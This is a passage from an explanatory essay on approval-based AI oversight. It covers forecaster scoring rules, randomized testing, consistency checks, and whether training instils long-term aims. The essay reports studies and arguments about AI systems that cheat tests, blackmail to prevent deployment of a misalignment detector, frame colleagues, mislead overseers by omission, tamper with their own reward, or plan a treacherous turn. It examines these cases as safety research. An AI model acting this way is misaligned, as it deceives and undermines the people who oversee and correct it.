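The forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, which earns it $p^2$ in expectation. That is now 0.36 if the overseer hires contractor B and 0.01 if she hires contractor A, so the forecaster has an incentive to get her to hire B, the better contractor.

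Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who asks one expert for a recommendation can get the action she most prefers for a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who both recommends an action and forecasts its results. Apart from the recommendation, the scoring rules they study can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about how good the result will be on average. If the rules also rewarded the expert for getting other details right, it could score higher by recommending a worse action whose details were easier to predict.

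This solves the contractor problem but creates another for approval-based AI. The forecaster's reward now rises when the action it recommended turns out well, so training optimizes it for outcomes. If "turns out well" means that the records look good, it will recommend plan C. The overseer has moved the outcome reward from the acting agent to the forecaster, and since she follows the forecaster's advice, it effectively chooses the actions.

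Scoring the recommendation against events that the choice doesn't affect avoids this in some cases. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes judging the recommended action in light of what happened, whether or not the decision maker took it. If an adviser says to carry an umbrella and it rains, the advice was good even if nobody took an umbrella. But if contractor A's repair fails, we still don't know whether contractor B would have succeeded. Plan B has the same problem, since the city can learn how the unusual pumping schedule works only by running it.

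The forecaster might also care which action the overseer takes for reasons unrelated to its score. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating such experts for decisions they dislike. If an expert would gain 3 from one decision and nothing from another, the principal pays it 3 whenever she makes the second, so it no longer gains by misleading her. Chen and colleagues point out that Boutilier assumes the decision doesn't affect the event the expert predicts. The principal also has to know what the expert wants, which is easier with a supplier who has a contract at stake than with an AI whose aims are in doubt.

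### Sometimes choosing at random

Another remedy still rewards forecasters for accuracy, but the overseer occasionally takes an action at random instead of the one with the best forecast, so that any forecast might be tested. Chen and colleagues prove that she must give every action some chance of being chosen, including those that look terrible, if she wants forecasters to have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them.

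A small chance alone isn't enough. Suppose she hires the contractor with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. With ordinary squared error, the honest forecaster's expected loss is about 0.24 and the dishonest one's is still only about 0.09. The overseer has to weight the rare tests more heavily by dividing the loss by the probability $\pi(a)$ with which she chose the action:

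$$\frac{(r_a-o)^2}{\pi(a)}.$$

On average the probabilities then cancel, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of its expected losses on both contractors, whichever one the overseer favours. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of $0.09+0.24=0.33$, while one that reports 5% for contractor B has an expected loss of about 0.63. Lying no longer benefits the forecaster, although the penalty is rare and large. If the overseer happens to hire contractor B and the repair succeeds, the lying forecaster loses about 90 points.

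The simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) show the same contrast. Learning agents could manipulate a decision market that always picked the best-looking action, whereas a randomized rule gave them an incentive to report accurately.

Random selection does little harm with contractors, since hiring the worse one 1% of the time lowers the average chance of success by half a percentage point. It is much more dangerous if one of the options could poison a city. An overseer who makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of taking a disastrous option at random, has about a 63% chance of taking at least one disastrous option. If such an option is drawn, she has to take it even if she believes the forecast of disaster, because the incentive depends on her doing so.

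She would exempt anything dangerous from the draw, so a forecaster can protect a false report by making it alarming enough. If it reports that plan B would burst the mains, nobody will try plan B at random and the report will go untested. Randomization therefore works best for decisions where mistakes do little harm, and the overseer least needs the forecaster's honesty in those decisions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

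A forecast can also change events when the overseer isn't choosing between options. Suppose the agent forecasts the risk of a water shortage and the overseer publishes the forecast. If the forecast is 5%, people carry on as usual and the chance of a shortage is 5%. If it is 99%, residents fill their bathtubs and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected squared error is about 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second. An agent rewarded only for accuracy therefore does better by predicting the shortage and causing it.

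Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition as a solution to both this and the contractor problem. At least two forecasters report on each action, and the scoring rule is zero-sum, so whatever one gains, the others lose. The simplest version subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's. The overseer is "optimistic", meaning that she considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

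In the contractor example, suppose both forecasters report 5% for contractor B so that she hires contractor A. Since they agree, their scores cancel and neither gains from the lower loss. One of them can do better by reporting the true 60%. The overseer then hires contractor B, and the honest forecaster beats its rival by an average of

$$(0.05-0.60)^2\approx0.30.$$

A forecaster that exaggerated, reporting 95% to get contractor A hired, would also lose to an honest rival, by about 0.72. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the overseer can identify the action she would most prefer without having to choose at random.

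In the shortage case, the overseer would have to treat publishing the warning as an action and ask for two forecasts, one assuming she publishes it and one assuming she stays silent. Once both forecasters have published 99%, a lone dissenter who says 5% would be wrong.

The proof covers only what each forecaster gains on its own. Two copies of the same model might collude on reports that favour a shared aim. They may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. And if the overseer scores them on the meter readings, they have no reason to mention the contaminants in plan C, just as the traders in the loan example had no reason to mention the hidden signal.

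### How well AI systems forecast

These incentive problems matter because AI systems have become quite good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute gave the best model an error score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The scores are squared errors adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best models are now about as good as superforecasters at such questions.

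Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for automated forecasters and compares them with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals still clearly did better. Most of the tournament questions resolved within weeks or months.

The horizons are much shorter than an overseer of a water supply would need. ForecastBench includes some questions that will take years to resolve, but it began in 2024, so no forecast that runs much beyond two years can have counted towards a score yet. The questions also concern things like elections, economic statistics and market prices, which the model normally doesn't influence. A good result shows that a model can weigh evidence about the world, but it is very little indication of whether the model would accurately forecast the effects of its own plan, particularly if its reward depended on the overseer accepting that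 plan.

The first of these abilities affects the choice between the two kinds of approval. If a model forecasts ordinary events as well as a superforecaster, an overseer who ignores it will often predict the next few months less accurately, so foresight-limited approval has a disadvantage even over short periods. She can check the model's forecasts soon enough to know how far to trust them.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

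Plan B pays off in year 15. If the agent makes its forecast in 2026, the first score arrives in 2041, long after anyone could have used it to correct the agent. One score wouldn't settle much anyway. Suppose the agent says 90% each time and is really right 80% of the time. After $n$ independent cases, the expected shortfall is $0.1n$ successes, while the number of successes would vary by about $0.3\sqrt n$ through chance even if its claim were true. The shortfall reaches twice that variation only at

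$$0.1n=2\times0.3\sqrt n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=36.$$

A city doesn't try 36 unusual pumping schedules, and if it did, the results would hardly be independent because the trials would share the same pipes, climate and engineers.

Designers can look for evidence that arrives sooner. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists proxy outcomes and outcomes observable before the decision among the known remedies for decision markets. After one year, the overseer could compare the pressure in the pipes with the forecast. This helps if early pressure predicts later wear, but someone has to know that it does, and a forecaster trained on the proxy learns to forecast the proxy rather than the wear. She could also test the agent on old decisions, giving it only the information available at the time. But archives contain results only for plans people tried, and the agent may already have read those results.

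The overseer can check forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known, by asking related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. Suppose the agent says in one conversation that plan B has an 80% chance of working without a failure for the next 15 years, and in another that it has a 70% chance for the next ten. At least one number is wrong, because any plan that works for 15 years has also worked for ten. She can spot the error without understanding the pumping schedule. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. They also published a set of questions that resolve in 2028, so that others can test whether the connection holds over longer periods.

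The checks can also make lying take more work. A forecaster that claims plan B has only a 5% chance of success should also predict more burst pipes, higher repair bills and earlier replacement of the pumps. If it is lying about the 5% but answers questions about these honestly, its answers will contradict the claim. The overseer can ask hundreds of such questions, and can put them to separate copies of the forecaster that can't see one another's answers.

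But forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. A 10% chance for contractor A and a 5% chance for contractor B violate no law of probability. The human simulator is hard to catch for the same reason. It describes the world as a sensible person would picture it after seeing the records, and that picture may be very consistent. If designers train an agent to pass the checks, they reward it for consistency, which an honest agent and a careful liar can both achieve. An agent that forecasts the records will predict clean readings for plan C in years 1, 10 and 15, and these answers will all agree.

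## Whether the agent comes to have aims of its own about the future

A forecaster that cares how things turn out in year 15 can bias its answers and still pass every consistency check. Training could make the agent care about year 15 even if the overseer rates one step at a time and never rewards it for what happens then. This is because training can strengthen a motive that nobody meant to reward, as long as the motive leads to behaviour that earns good ratings.

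Filan began his interview with Lindner by separating two causes of bad behaviour. Training may reward the behaviour, which researchers call outer misalignment, or the agent may want something bad from early on but behave well throughout training, which is called inner misalignment. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment.

### Planning ahead without caring about the result

Ngo and Shah disagreed about most of the case for myopic training, but they agreed that such training need not produce myopic thinking. Shah thought it especially unlikely to do so in generally intelligent systems. An agent that has to predict far-sighted ratings will probably reason about long-run consequences itself.

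An AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything to happen in the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. She asks an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward she gives each suggestion as soon as she reads it. If she can recognize good steps, its best way to get that reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money. Carlsmith suggests thinking of this AI as a succession of agents, each with a very short-term aim. If she judges badly, he expects it to suggest plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for the AI to take over.

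Ideally, an approval-directed agent would care only about the short term. Carlsmith acknowledges, however, that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to build such an agent. He also thinks that someone could fairly easily turn one into a dangerous long-term optimizer.

### How ratings could reinforce a desire about the future

Byrnes doubts that the agent's aims would stay short-term. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he grants that step-by-step approval prevents one route to a power-seeking AI, in which the AI grabs a little power, is scored higher for it, and learns to grab more. He worries about a second route, called a treacherous turn, in which the AI never seeks power during training but does so the first time it has a real chance.

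His argument starts from the agent's need to predict its ratings. The auditor rates a proposal partly by what she expects to come of it, and her expectations have some connection to what will actually happen, so accurate forecasts help the agent predict her ratings. For the same reason, the futures the agent expects tend to correlate with the ratings it gets. An agent that learns to value whatever usually accompanies a high rating may then come to value some of those futures for their own sake. As long as the auditor would rate those futures well, wanting them improves the agent's next proposal, and training strengthens the desire.

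Byrnes concedes that if the agent gives up some of its current rating to benefit a later step, training will discourage it from doing so again. But training can make this correction only when the agent's desire conflicts with the rating, and the correction has to come in time. A very capable agent may meet its first serious conflict in a situation unlike anything in training, and its plan may succeed on the first attempt, after which nobody could correct it.

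He also expects the agent to keep the first workable motive it finds, because training gives it no reason to switch to another that predicts its past ratings equally well. That first motive might be "do what the overseer would approve of", but it might also be "keep the water records spotless".

A long-term desire is dangerous only in an agent that can act on it, and Byrnes thinks that approving finished proposals also trains the skills to do so. During its hours of sealed thinking, the AI can improve a proposal by considering how the audit will go, breaking the problem into subgoals and inventing strategies that no person would use. It could then use one of its proposals as the first step of a plan that serves its own ends. Byrnes wouldn't worry if each step allowed only a little hidden computation, but then he wouldn't expect the AI to achieve much.

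Like Byrnes's argument about the alignment tax, all this assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement. Several steps in the argument are also matters of judgement. It is hard to dispute that expectations correlate with ratings, but a correlation between two things doesn't guarantee that an agent will come to want one of them. Byrnes says only that he strongly expects this by default.

### Better forecasts, fewer corrections

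Byrnes does not compare foresight-limited approval with informed approval, but his reasoning implies that the choice between them matters. Training can weaken a desire only when acting on it lowers the agent's rating. To see how often that happens with the water plans, suppose one agent wants the city's water supply to do well, another wants spotless records, and both can foresee the results of every plan. For each agent, the table shows how far the rating of its preferred plan falls below the best available rating. In the last column, the overseer has a forecast of the records but no explanation of how they come about.

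| What the agent wants | Plans on offer | Plan it prefers | Shortfall under foresight-limited approval | Shortfall under informed approval, full account | Shortfall under informed approval, records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good water supply | A, B | B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spotless records | A, B | B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A good water supply | A, B, C | B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Spotless records | A, B, C | C | 1 | 29 | 0 |

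When the only options are plans A and B, informed approval never penalizes either desire. Both agents prefer plan B, which the overseer rates highest, so training does not distinguish them from an agent that only wants approval. Foresight-limited approval penalizes both desires because the overseer prefers plan A. Her limited foresight therefore creates training pressure against any desire about the distant future, good or bad.

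A little probability shows how quickly these corrections become rare. Suppose the agent wants the results it forecasts, and compare two plans at a time. If the difference in forecast value and the difference in rating follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, they favour different plans with probability

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5 this happens in one in three comparisons, at 0.9 in about one in seven, and at 0.99 in about one in 22. Informed approval raises the correlation towards 1, because the ratings increasingly come from the agent's own forecasts. In this respect Byrnes's argument is stronger against informed approval.

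Plan C complicates this. If it comes up in training and the overseer gets a full account of it, the agent that wants spotless records loses 29 points under informed approval but only one under foresight-limited approval. Good information makes corrections rarer but much larger. However, this agent may write the account itself. It has a strong reason to leave out the contaminants, and if it does, the overseer rates plan C 12 and training reinforces the desire she would most want to remove.

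Foresight-limited approval doesn't rule out long-term aims either. Its corrections weaken where the overseer's forecasts are as good as the agent's, so a desire about next month could easily survive. Nobody knows whether an agent would extend that desire to later years. Carlsmith thinks training on short episodes is more likely to produce long-term goals if it is meant to produce long-term optimization. He says developers already do this when they train a chatbot on brief conversations to refuse help with a bomb that might not go off for ten years. On his view, both kinds of approval carry some of this risk, because both use today's ratings to train the agent to serve the future.

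### Committing its later selves

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a version of this problem, since a MONA agent might take a single action that commits its future selves to its own goals. Training gives it no reason to do this, but an agent selected for its other abilities might also think this is a good idea. They don't think this is inevitable, but they call it a reasonable concern and credit it largely to discussions such as Ngo's essay.

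A commenter on the MONA announcement compared a MONA agent to a standard economic model in which each generation looks after its own welfare and plans knowing that the next will do the same. One generation may then want to limit the next one's choices. Shah hoped there would be little conflict between the agent's successive steps, since a single overseer rates them all with the long term in mind, though he thought a bad enough overseer could create such conflict.

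*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines how much an agent's separate actions would cooperate. It uses "fitness-seeker" for an agent that aims at whatever makes training keep it, or at something close to that, such as reward. One kind of fitness-seeker wants the highest reward for a whole task. Another wants only the highest return on its current action, meaning the total by which training reinforces that action. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the two behave identically, so ordinary training can produce either. MONA gives each action its own return and so favours an agent that cares only about the current action. The essay adds that MONA could instead produce a jumble of other drives.

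An agent of that kind would be safer, because taking control of anything important with a single action is nearly impossible. Several actions would have to work together, and once a later action gained control of the reward, the agent would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that had helped. Redwood Research is not much reassured by this, because the agent could then reward those actions while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight regard for them could be enough to make it do so.

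The essay also gives a reason to worry about small desires like the ones Byrnes describes. Suppose an agent cares mostly about its current rating and only slightly about the distant future. If it reflects on its values, its concern for the future may eventually dominate, because the agent has little reason to pass a goal on to later versions of itself unless the goal is long-term.

On the other side, Redwood Research suggests that an agent that earns good ratings only as a means to a hidden goal has to do extra reasoning, which training never uses and may therefore erode. This is less reassuring against Byrnes's argument, because the desire he describes leads directly to well-rated proposals during training, without the agent having to hide it or reason around it.

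### Approving the agent's thoughts as well

Christiano answers by proposing that approval govern Arthur's internal steps as well as its actions. In his Arbital essay, he argues that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps that Hugh rates highly adds up to behaviour Hugh approves of, just as steps that each maximize some quantity add up to behaviour that maximizes it.

Internal approval is meant to keep the agent from searching for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, but it protects him less well against mistakes the agent finds by accident. If Hugh would mistakenly rate plan C highly, the agent might still come across that plan while looking for cheaper treatment processes, a search Hugh would happily approve.

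Hugh's approval can't direct every step of the agent's computation. Working out whether he approves is a calculation, and if every part of it needed his approval first, the agent would never start. In Christiano's solution, the smallest steps follow the program or a simple rule of thumb, as they do in a goal-directed machine, and Hugh's approval governs the choice of program or rule.

He was much less sure that anyone could build this. He wrote that the most important question for further research was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent is possible without goal-directed behaviour inside it, and he guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. One difficulty is that the world contains far more examples of what leads to what than of what a particular person approves of. He also worried about designers who search through possible agents by testing how each one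 behaves, while knowing little about what goes on inside. They might find an agent that earns approval in every test because it pursues some other goal. He pointed out that evolution selected people for reproducing, but people don't reliably try to have as many children as possible.

Christiano thought in 2014 that developers were unlikely to build whole agents this way, but today's large models come uncomfortably close. Their developers adjust billions of numbers to improve measured behaviour and have limited insight into the result. Rating a model's written reasoning would partly substitute for internal approval, but DeepSeek found it hard even to define the steps, and the writing may not include everything the model computes. Byrnes would rather work on the agent's motivation directly, using what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and he doesn't think approval makes that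 any easier.

### What training has done to behaviour in other settings

Karnofsky, whose scheme Byrnes was analysing, was more hopeful. As Byrnes quotes him, he accepted that an agent might acquire unintended goals under step-by-step approval, but thought this approach "noticeably less likely" to cause trouble than training that reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Byrnes shares some of this optimism for models that learn almost entirely by imitating human writing, because their plans would tend to use means and seek ends typical of people. He thinks approval adds little to that reason for optimism, and that hours of unsupervised thinking between proposals would undermine it.

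Recent experiments support part of Karnofsky's view. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran, and its instructions hinted at how. They then put the trained model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

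Jose and Stastny set out to replicate a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In the replication, models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across the whole set of evaluations, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such change. Reinforcing one unintended behaviour can therefore affect many others, and an overseer who reliably refuses to reward it may avoid the wider damage too. But she would have to catch it within a single step, because the cheating here needed no plan across steps and MONA's myopic training would not have prevented it.

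When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the other evaluations as models that had never learned to. Nearly the same rewards had therefore led to quite different conduct on those evaluations. (Golechha and colleagues, who ran a similar replication in 2026, found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.) If approval works in the same way, an agent may learn different things from an overseer who knowingly permits an action and from one it has fooled, even if both give it a 9.

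Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same attitude in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and kept that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. So an overseer can't rely on what an agent says about its values to predict how later training will change it.

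None of this tests Byrnes's argument directly. *Fitness-Seekers* presents an argument but no experiments. Jose and Stastny ran experiments, but they rewarded the model for passing tests rather than for earning an overseer's approval. Their evaluations also measured what the model did in invented situations, which is only indirect evidence of what it wants. The trading scenario comes closest to Byrnes's concern, since the model could gain influence beyond its immediate task, but it doesn't show whether a desire for influence guided the model during training.

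Redwood Research discusses a more direct check, which it calls an honest test. Developers give the AI full control of its own training on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what they are doing. If it believes them, an AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. An AI that cares about year 15 would leave the reward alone so that the developers deploy it. An AI with no aims of its own would also leave the reward alone.
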